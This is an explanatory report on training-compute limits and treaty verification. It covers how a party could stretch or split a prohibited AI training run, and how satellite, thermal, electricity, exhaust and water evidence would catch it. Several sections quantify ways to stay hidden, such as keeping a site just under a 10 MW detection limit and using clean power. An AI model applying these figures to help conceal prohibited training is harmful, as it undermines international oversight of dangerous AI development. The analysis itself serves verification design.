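# Stretching or splitting a prohibited AI training run to avoid detection, and what it does to detection lag

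## What training limits measure and what a cheating party can change

Training limits regulate or forbid AI models according to how much computation developers use to train them. The European Union and California have rules of this kind for the largest models, and researchers have proposed an international agreement that would go much further by banning training above a fixed amount of computation. Such a ban would need a verifier, whether an international authority or a rival state's intelligence services, able to detect secret training of forbidden models. A cheating party could use fewer chips and train for longer (stretching), which keeps the site small and its power demand low but gives others more time to notice. Or it could divide the work among several sites or periods (splitting), so that each part looked small. How much either method helps depends on what the limit counts and how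 quickly the verifier receives evidence.

### Counting a training run

Current AI models consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly pass enormous amounts of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and change the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its run. Chip makers rate their products in operations per second. Hardware is usually compared with Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same capacity. H100-equivalents therefore measure how fast hardware can add to a run's total FLOP.

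A short identity connects them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center, give it in this form:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. For language models it usually lies between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the training compute at 2.1×10^25 FLOP. That much computation would take these chips 31 days at full speed, about 52 days at 60% utilization, and about five months at 20%.

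A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, one H100 does almost exactly 10^21 FLOP in a month, so the chip-month, one chip running for one month, is a convenient unit. At a given efficiency, a run of a given size needs a fixed number of chip-months, and whoever carries it out can only choose how to spread them across chips and time.

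| Training compute | Chip-months (H100, 40% utilization) | Chips for a 3-month run | Chips for a 1-year run | Chips for a 2-year run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 800 | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 480,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

### Limits on totals and limits on capacity

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have used this arithmetic to set two kinds of threshold. A total-compute threshold limits the left side of the identity, which is the number of operations that go into a model, however long they take. A capacity threshold applies to the number and speed of the chips in one group, regardless of how long they run. Total compute is useful because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and regulators can estimate it before release. Capacity helps inspectors decide where to look.

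| Instrument | Total-compute threshold | Capacity threshold | What applies above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | none | Developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | none | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties up to $1 million | State law since 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP per run (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | 10^20 operations a second per cluster | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked; in effect October 2023 to January 2025 |
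| MIRI treaty proposal | 10^24 FLOP per run (monitoring from 10^22) | 16 H100-equivalents | Ban on the run; registration and monitoring of the cluster | Draft, not in force anywhere |

The European rule survived amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems and widened the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. The National Law Review reported that the duties for general-purpose models, which are tied to the 10^25 line, stayed on their original timetable. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising that line to 10^26 because it covers too many older models. All three government instruments require reports and tests but do not ban runs, so a developer who crosses the line has much less reason to hide than one who faces a ban.

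The ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary*, a draft published in May 2026, keeps these limits and includes a separate ban on post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's proposal is the strictest in print and the only one in the table that pairs a prohibition with a low capacity threshold, so it serves as the main test case for evasion.

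The capacity rule in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty draft uses the term "covered chip cluster", which *Article II* originally defined as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, hardware that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. It takes three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building to exceed that limit. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network on the same job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 gigabits a second because it is slower than the connections inside AI data centers but faster than almost any home internet connection. In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory. Under the "same job"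 condition, splitting a training run between two sites still leaves them legally one cluster, however slow the connection between them, though an inspector who finds one site may struggle to prove that the other exists.

The draft also counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever count is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers speeds up a run without reducing its official size.

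### What each choice can get under

Suppose a party needs 10^25 FLOP and has a year instead of three months. By the arithmetic above, it can use 800 chips instead of 3,200. If the law requires registration of any cluster above 1,000 chips, the slower run avoids registration. It is still subject to any limit on total compute, because it uses the same number of chip-hours. An infrared satellite that cannot detect sites below a certain heat output in effect also has a capacity threshold, and stretching can bring a run under it.

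Splitting a training run across ten sites with a tenth of the chips each, or into ten successive stretches with a tenth of the operations each, doesn't change the total compute. The parts get under a total-compute threshold only if nobody adds them up, either because the rule treats each part as a separate run or because the verifier never learns that they belong together. This is why the EU Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, though how to define that amount is disputed.

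How long an unregistered site needs to break the rules depends on where drafters set the capacity threshold relative to the training thresholds. A site that stays at 16 H100-equivalents, at 40% utilization, would pass MIRI's monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. It would take five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, or two and a half with 8-bit numbers, so a party in a hurry to break the ban would have to use several sites. The repealed American order had a much looser cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that line could have completed a 10^26 run in a month. This did little harm because the order required only reports, but in a treaty with a ban it would have made the capacity threshold almost useless for finding violations.

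### Detection lag and the length of a run

Detection lag is the time from the start of a prohibited run until the verifier has evidence of it. It excludes the earlier construction of the data center, which may give the verifier advance warning. Whether a lag is short or long depends on the length of the run. If evidence arrives during training, other states can press for a halt while the cheating party's model is unfinished. If it arrives afterwards, that party has a finished model, stored in files it can copy and move. Late evidence can still support sanctions and help deter the next attempt, but it cannot prevent the first. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warnings that are "reliable" and also "early", which means they come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. They trace this pair of requirements to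 American plans for atomic energy control in 1946.

Stretching a training run changes both how long it lasts and how long it takes to detect. Suppose a verifier would need six months on average to find a certain three-month run, so the run finishes first. If the party uses a quarter of the chips, the run lasts twelve months, and a verifier who still needs six would find it halfway through. But a smaller operation is also harder to find. If the detection lag also grows fourfold, to two years, the cheating party neither gains nor loses by slowing down. If it grows more than fourfold, stretching helps the cheating party. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes the same tradeoff. Informants and intelligence work are more effective against long operations, while fast ones involve more hardware, more money and more visible activity. Rahman expects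 that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs. That is a judgment about incentives, not based on observed cases, and the choice could go the other way if a detection method that gets more chances with each month of operation proved strong.

Training the most advanced models usually takes two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier language-model runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Training compute has grown much faster, about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

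| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of MIRI's 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3×10^24 FLOP | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 21 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 FLOP | 66 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 500 |

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is the largest run on Epoch AI's public record. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, or about 337,000 chip-months, but warns that xAI's public statements are vague. Epoch AI's compute and chip-hour estimates together imply a utilization of 57%, near the top of the usual range. The growth trend would put the biggest undisclosed runs of 2026 well above 10^27 FLOP. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of it could work on one model, it would match Grok 4's chip-hours in a week and reach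 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. No plausible detection lag is shorter than that, so a verifier could only deal with such a site by monitoring it permanently. A party would need to consider stretching or splitting a run only if it had no unmonitored site of that size.

These totals cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A cheating party that copied published methods could skip much of that research. A party that had to develop its own methods would be using chips in secret for some time before the period counted as detection lag began.

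### The three choices and the evidence against them

A cheating party can rearrange a run of fixed size in three ways, alone or in combination. It can use fewer chips for longer, which lowers the first factor in the identity and raises the last. It can spread the chips over more sites, each a node in the same run, which lengthens the run only to the extent that slow links between sites reduce efficiency. Or it can split the run into successive segments, pausing or changing location between them, and pass the partly trained model from one segment to the next.

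Wasil and colleagues list ten methods that a verifier can use to detect such a run. States can use five of them without the suspect's consent: satellite and infrared imagery, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require access, because they are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that could report their location or their use. How stretching or splitting a run affects each method depends on what the method measures. Heat and electricity demand depend on how many chips run in one place at one time, and a party can lower that number by stretching the run over more time or splitting it across sites. A register of every chip and its hours of work measures total chip-months, which neither stretching nor splitting reduces. Whistleblowers come from the people who know about the operation, and the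 number of those people tends to rise with each extra site and month.

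## Fewer chips for longer: the effect on power, heat and visibility

Suppose a party wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's proposal, on H100s at 40% utilization. The job takes about 2.9 million chip-days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling brings the figure to roughly 1.3 kilowatts (kW). That leaves the party with choices like these:

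| | 100 days | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 29,200 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Average power | 38 MW | 10 MW | 5 MW |
| Total energy | 91 GWh | 91 GWh | 91 GWh |

Each chip-day takes about 31 kilowatt-hours, so the run uses 91 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at any speed. A verifier who could add up all the electricity a site ever used would therefore get the same signal from a slow run as from a fast one, but a sensor that responds to power at one moment gets about a seventh as much signal from the two-year version as from the 100-day one. The slower run also needs a smaller, cheaper site. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates the size of data centers, puts the typical cost at $30 million per megawatt (MW), so the party would spend about $160 million instead of $1.1 billion.

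The 1.3 kW is an average, and other reasonable assumptions would change it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how treaty enforcement weakens as secret sites get smaller, uses 1 kW per chip. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, and Epoch AI's allowances for networking, cooling and losses would raise that to between 1.7 and 2 kW per chip at peak. The one-year site could therefore average 8 MW or need a 16 MW connection. This matters because the best evidence on satellite detection separates sites above and below 10 MW.

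Newer chips can shrink the site without stretching the run. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of power for computing equipment, or 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that later efficiency, with a fifth added for cooling and other losses, the same run would need 15 MW for 100 days, 4 MW for a year or 2 MW for two years, and its total energy would fall to 37 GWh. Some new hardware saves no power. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects 1.75 million H100-equivalents on 1,925 MW at a site using Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 1.3 kW each with the same fifth added. A verifier who keeps the most efficient chips out of secret sites also keeps those sites larger and easier to see.

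### Optical images and cooling equipment

Optical satellite images show buildings and outdoor equipment but not how many chips are running inside. Epoch AI's analysts distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most informative because their size depends on how much heat they must remove. The analysts count the units, measure the fans and calculate the cooling capacity in megawatts. At Google's Omaha site, they found seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

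Each of those towers can remove about 30 MW of heat. The one-year version of the run would need a third of one tower's capacity, and the two-year version would need a sixth.

The main published test of how small a site analysts can still recognize is Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether analysts would recognize a 5 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

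They also give a physical reason to expect a change near that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual. At 1 MW the usual equipment is an air-cooled chiller, a long box also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The two-year version of the run is at the bottom of the range where cooling towers make economic sense.

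Epoch AI's experience suggests a much higher limit. It warns that its survey may miss many data centers under 100 MW, and it estimates that the survey covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Much of the gap between 10 and 100 MW arises because a classifier only has to recognize a site in an image that somebody has chosen, whereas a survey has to find the site first. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or permits and then looks for it in overhead images, and a secret site would provide none of those leads. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that optical images alone are enough to find even very large data centers whose location is unknown,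 because the buildings are too generic.

A state could probably afford satellite images of an entire country. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over a country the size of China would cost at least $144 million, and major powers also have their own satellites. Clouds would delay some images, though, and a person or program would then have to sort through millions of buildings. Resolution matters because fans on individual cooling units are visible at 30 centimeters per pixel, while the free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, show little more than cleared land and large roofs.

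Even large sites can mislead analysts. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which already holds the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, has no external cooling equipment because it cools its chips directly with outside air. A verifier who searched only for towers and chillers would miss this site, one of the largest AI sites in the world, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get denser.

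Optical images are most useful during construction. Images of the planned 100 MW Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates showed fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. Later images showed unfinished foundations in the same month that the developer declared the steel structures complete. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a verifier may get a long warning before training starts. Stretching a run weakens that warning, because a site of a few megawatts may fit into an existing building.

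### Heat and exhaust

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging especially promising because this heat is hard to mask. How well it works depends on the area over which the satellite's sensor averages. Five megawatts spread over a square 500 meters on a side is 20 watts per square meter. Over a 100-meter square, it is 500 watts per square meter, about half the strength of midday sunlight. However, most of the heat rises as warm air or vapor, and the satellite measures only the temperature of surfaces.

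*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that even coarse sensors can detect data centers. It uses satellite measurements of land temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid, at more than 6,000 data centers outside dense cities. Temperatures rose by 2°C on average when the sites began operating, and the paper assumes that waste heat was the cause.

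The blogger Andy Masley argues that the warming measured in the study came from roofs and parking lots. Sunlit buildings and pavement can be 20°C hotter than grass, so about six acres of new construction would raise the average temperature of a 500-meter square by 2°C, regardless of what the buildings were used for. Masley also calculates that if all the waste heat from a 100 MW site went into the ground within 1.6 kilometers, it would supply 12.5 watts per square meter, less than the 15 needed for the 1.5°C rise that the study reports over that area. With the 2% to 5% that might reach the ground, the warming would be 0.02 to 0.05°C.

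Masley can't explain why the rise comes so suddenly at the recorded opening date. But data centers usually fill with servers over months, so waste heat would not cause a sudden jump either. The study also has no comparison group of warehouses or shopping centers. The physical argument is stronger. For a verifier, a 2°C rise on a coarse grid is a sign of new construction, and a 5 MW site in an old building might not cause any rise.

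Finer thermal sensors exist. The Landsat satellite measures surface temperature at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat. The British company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel, in which the cooling systems and substations stood out. That resolution would help show whether a suspicious building is running at full load, including at night, when sunlight doesn't interfere. However, each SatVu image covers only about 16 square kilometers, so covering China once would take 600,000 images. Heat also reveals little about a building's purpose, because a bitcoin mine and an AI data center give off the same kind. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, but nobody has published a minimum detectable size for data centers at this resolution.

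The clearest measurement of a detection limit comes from air pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) examines the gas turbines that power the Colossus 2 data center, using two-week averages of readings from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes North America every hour in cells of 2 by 4.5 kilometers. The turbines started up in late 2025, and a plume first appeared in the December data, at about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. That corresponds to about 570 MW of installed capacity at the paper's average emission rate for turbines without exhaust treatment. The permit for 41 permanent turbines with exhaust treatment allows about 47 kilograms an hour, which the method could not have detected. A very large site can therefore stay below this limit if its exhaust is clean or its power comes from the grid.

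### Electricity and water

A utility's meters record electricity use around the clock. Offices and shops use much less at night, while a data center draws nearly constant power during a training run. Wasil and colleagues suggest that verifiers with accurate data on a site's electricity use could estimate how many operations it performed, but warn that coarse data may reveal only large violations.

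Power monitoring requires access to the utility's records, through either its cooperation or a spy inside it, and a site with its own generators may not appear in those records. Smaller sites also put less strain on the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the local utility supplied xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis with 8 MW from an existing substation and 142 MW from a new one. The 100-day version of the run would probably need new grid equipment. The two-year version could have run on the old substation, which would have removed one of the three features that image analysts look for.

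No one is publicly known to have found a secret AI site through electricity data. The nearest precedent is the US Energy Information Administration's survey of cryptocurrency mines, which identified 137 sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW per site.

Water records are even weaker evidence. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that cooled itself entirely this way would use around 36 million gallons over the whole run, however long it lasted. But many sites recirculate their cooling water or use air. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a report that Microsoft data centers will use up to 8.4 million gallons a year, less than half of what the 5 MW version would evaporate. A building with low water use could therefore still be hosting a prohibited run, though high use could add to suspicion.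 Koopmanschap and Barten compared the detection methods in eight treaty proposals, and none of the methods was water monitoring.

Applied to the worked example, these figures give the following:

| Evidence | 38 MW for 100 days | 10 MW for 1 year | 5 MW for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical image of the right address | Recognizable | At the tested limit | Untested; smaller sites all missed |
| Landsat passes during the run | 6 | 23 | 46 |
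| Nitrogen oxides from untreated gas turbines | 35 kg an hour | 10 kg an hour | 5 kg an hour |
| Water, with full evaporative cooling | 360,000 gallons a day | 99,000 gallons a day | 49,000 gallons a day |

### Why detection lag jumps

The slower run gives Landsat 46 passes over the site instead of six. The extra passes make detection much more likely if the site is above the sensor's minimum detectable size, so that each pass has even a small independent chance of success. They add little if the site's heat is lost in the normal variation among nearby roofs.

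As an invented example, suppose a verifier searches a country's satellite images every three months and finds every site of 10 MW or more but none smaller. Suppose also that informants and all other methods together have a 3% chance per month of exposing any run. The next search finds the one-year version, which draws 10.4 MW, after about six weeks on average. If the party removes 5% of the chips, the site draws 9.9 MW and the run takes 19 days longer. Only the other methods can then find it, and they take 33 months on average, long after the run has ended. If the chance of detection had fallen in proportion to power, the same change would have lengthened the lag by about 5%.

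A verifier who averaged the lag over sites of all sizes would be planning for the wrong case, because a well-informed party would choose a size just below the limit. At that size, satellites contribute almost nothing and the lag depends on other means of detection.

Real limits are less sharp than this, which helps the verifier. Recognition gets worse over a range of sizes, and a party that doesn't know how good a rival's satellites are must leave a margin, which slows its run. The limit can also change during the run. A party that began a two-year run in January 2026 would have faced a new thermal satellite within three months. Analysts can also re-examine old images with better software. The verifier therefore has reason to keep the true limit secret and to keep improving it, especially since a run slowed beyond a certain point is no longer worth finishing.

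### Five megawatts among ordinary users

A 5 MW site uses as much power as about 4,000 American homes do on average, in one place, day and night. It needs heavy transformers and substantial cooling, and if it is on the grid, the utility knows its address. A government can therefore list every such user on its own territory, but a foreign verifier would need that government's help or good intelligence.

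Electricity data can narrow the search to a list of sites, but the list is long, and the detection lag depends on how quickly inspectors work through it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses also draw 10 MW or more around the clock. There are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 MW, not counting cold-storage warehouses and other steady users. An inspectorate that could check 20 sites a week would need about 15 months to check 1,325 sites and 29 years to check 30,000.

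Combining detection methods shortens the list of suspect sites. A large, flat electricity load is more suspicious in a small building, because a hospital that draws 5 MW covers far more floor space than 4,000 chips do. Public registration of legitimate data centers would shorten the list further. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 can't be ruled out. The 29,200-chip version of the run falls within that range, so a skilled party might not have to stretch it.

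For such reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward and less on finding secret data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. But if satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, a party that keeps its H100s in one place must spend at least a year on a 10^26 FLOP run to avoid detection, which gives the other methods at least a year to detect it.

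## How long a stretched run remains worth running

Chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer who spends a year training one model can end up with a worse one than a rival who starts later. This also limits how long a cheating party can usefully stretch a run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for that limit. The result depends entirely on how fast the field is improving, which MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to slow down.

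### Why a later run overtakes a long one

A developer who must finish a model by a fixed date, and who will buy all the chips at the start, has to choose when to start. Starting earlier gives the chips longer to run, but starting later brings more performance per dollar, better training methods and probably a bigger budget. The developer wants to maximize effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A method that needs half the operations for the same result is twice as efficient.

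All three improvements compound, so the formula uses continuous growth rates. Each rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, g_S = ln 3 = 1.10. If chip performance per dollar grows by 35% a year, g_H = ln 1.35 = 0.30. The third rate, g_I, is for spending. For a developer who starts at time s and must finish at time D,

effective compute = B × e^((g_H + g_S + g_I) × s) × (D − s)

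where B is what a year of training would yield if it began today. The exponential term grows with a later start, while the last term shrinks. The product is largest where its derivative with respect to s is zero, which happens when

(g_H + g_S + g_I) × (D − s) = 1

Since D − s is the length of the run, T, the best length is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

With the chip and software rates above and no growth in spending, the longest run worth doing, T, is 8.6 months. Starting a month later improves chips and methods by about 12%, but it also shortens an 8.6-month run by about 12%. In a longer run, the lost month is a smaller share of the time, so the developer gains by waiting.

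B drops out of the result, so the best length is the same for a party with $10 million as for one with $10 billion. The formula gives an optimum, not a hard limit. With the same deadline, a run yields 18% less effective compute at half the best length, 26% less at twice the best length, and 59% less at three times the best length.

### Which growth rates to use

Sevilla and colleagues began with chips alone. Performance per dollar was then doubling every 2.46 years, which gives a best length of 3.6 years. For software they used a 44-fold gain in efficiency over seven years, measured on image recognition, and this cut the figure to 15 months. Growth in spending cut it again, to 6.5 months. Later estimates put new rates into the same formula:

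| Case | Chip performance per dollar, yearly | Software efficiency, yearly | Spending, yearly | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, chips only | 1.32× | not counted | not counted | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, chips and software | 1.32× | 1.72× | not counted | 15 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all three | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI's 2025 update | 1.35× | 3× | not counted | 8.6 months |
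| Rahman, without a treaty | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under a treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 24 months |

The drop from 15 months to 8.6 comes almost entirely from the software rate, which Epoch AI based on language models. Epoch AI's 90% range for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The further drop to 4.5 months comes from counting spending. Epoch AI left spending out because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so they don't need to delay the start until the money arrives.

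That argument is only partly right. In May 2026, Epoch AI extended the 2022 study to cover a developer that keeps adding chips but stays with the training methods it chose at the start. At the 2022 rates, the best run length in this case was 10.2 months. Growing budgets still favor a later start, because much of the computation happens late in the run, on recently bought chips but with old methods. With Rahman's software and spending rates and the newest chip rate, the same equation gives a best length of about six months.

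The 2026 estimates for chips and spending barely change these figures. Epoch AI now puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49× a year and growth in training costs at 3.5×. With software progress still at 3×, the best run length is 4.4 months. The 3.5× figure looks about right, since total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for software, which gives five months.

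The rate of software progress is much less certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools estimates equivalent to 2.5× to 3.2× a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10× when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6× when data and model size stay fixed. The highest estimates are for catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

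At today's chip and spending rates, even going from 1.6× to 20× shortens the best run length only from 5.7 months to 2.6. Nobody in an unrestricted race has much reason to train for a year. A party that trained for a year anyway, to keep its site below 10 MW, would get about half the effective compute that a 4.5-month run could deliver by the same date.

### What a treaty does to the limit

Rahman needed a time limit for a simulator of training spread over many small sites, and chose the treaty rates after corresponding with the people who wrote MIRI's proposal. The proposal is meant to stop all progress in AI chips and algorithms. Rahman assumes that it would only partly succeed, with hardware still improving by 6% a year and software by 50%, and that spending would grow by 3% a year, in line with the economy. As continuous rates, these are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493.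 The time limit is 1/0.493, or 2.03 years (740 days).

Software makes up 82% of that sum, so the 740 days are mostly a guess about how well a ban on research would work. Other guesses, with hardware and spending as Rahman has them, give very different answers:

| Software progress under the treaty | Best length |
|---|---|
| None | 11 years |
| 25% a year | 3.2 years |
| 50% a year (Rahman) | 2 years |
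| 2× a year | 15 months |
| 3× a year | 10 months |
| 10× a year | 5 months |

The best evidence for a figure as low as 50% comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much computation each one saved. Most saved little. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale). One was the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and amount of data. The savings from both grow with the size of the run. They estimate a total gain since 2012 of 3,360-fold at the scale of leading models in 2023, but it could be as little as 20-fold for very small runs. If that pattern holds, a cap on training compute would slow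 software progress even without a ban on research.

But as Epoch AI points out, their experiments were tiny, using at most 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results over about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs, and that under a lasting limit they might look for methods that suit small ones. Better data may also explain much of the past gain, and it is unclear how well a ban on algorithm research would stop people from improving data. A rate of 50% is possible, but so is 2× or 3×, in which case the best run length would be 10 to 15 months.

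If Rahman's rates are right, the treaty makes a smaller, slower site more attractive to a cheating party by slowing progress. Stretching the previous section's 10^26 FLOP run from 4.5 months to 24 reduces the number of H100s from about 21,000 to 4,000. Power falls from 28 MW, well above the tested satellite limit of 10 MW, to 5 MW. A year-long run, which would lose half its potential in an open race, loses only 18% under the treaty.

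Slower software progress makes stretching more attractive compared with a quick run, which is awkward for a verifier. That is a poor argument for leaving research alone, because slower progress also reduces what any secret site can achieve. Suppose a hidden site needs two years to train a model today. If software improves threefold a year, the same chips will need only 2.7 months for that model two years from now. If it improves 50% a year, they will need 10.7 months. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because the cluster size at which monitoring starts would otherwise have to fall threefold every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) extends the trend to the point where a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model and limits on computing would no longer work.

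A cheating party may also care less about money than about how many chips it can hide. Falling chip prices and a growing budget then give it no reason to wait, and software progress is the only reason to keep the run short. If software improves by 50% a year, the best run length for a hidden stock of fixed size is 30 months. Losses also grow slowly beyond the optimum. Under Rahman's rates, a three-year run yields only 8% less effective compute than the optimal 740-day run, so a verifier can't treat 740 days as the longest run that anyone would attempt.

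### How well the formula describes real runs

Past developers don't seem to have planned their runs this way. In a sample of 95 runs up to early 2023, the average run used chips that were 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the performance per dollar. Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so most developers could have gained by continuing. The longest run in the sample lasted six months. That fits nearly all versions of the formula, but it also fits a simpler explanation, such as developers wanting to release their models quickly.

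The formula fits poorly partly because it charges the full price of the chips to a single run. Companies reuse their chips for other work or rent them, and a company that rents would do best to wait and then train briefly on many chips. A secret project probably can't rent thousands of chips without attracting attention, so in this respect the formula may suit a cheating party better than the companies it was written for. But a cheating party could still use its hidden chips for a second model, which would favor a shorter first run.

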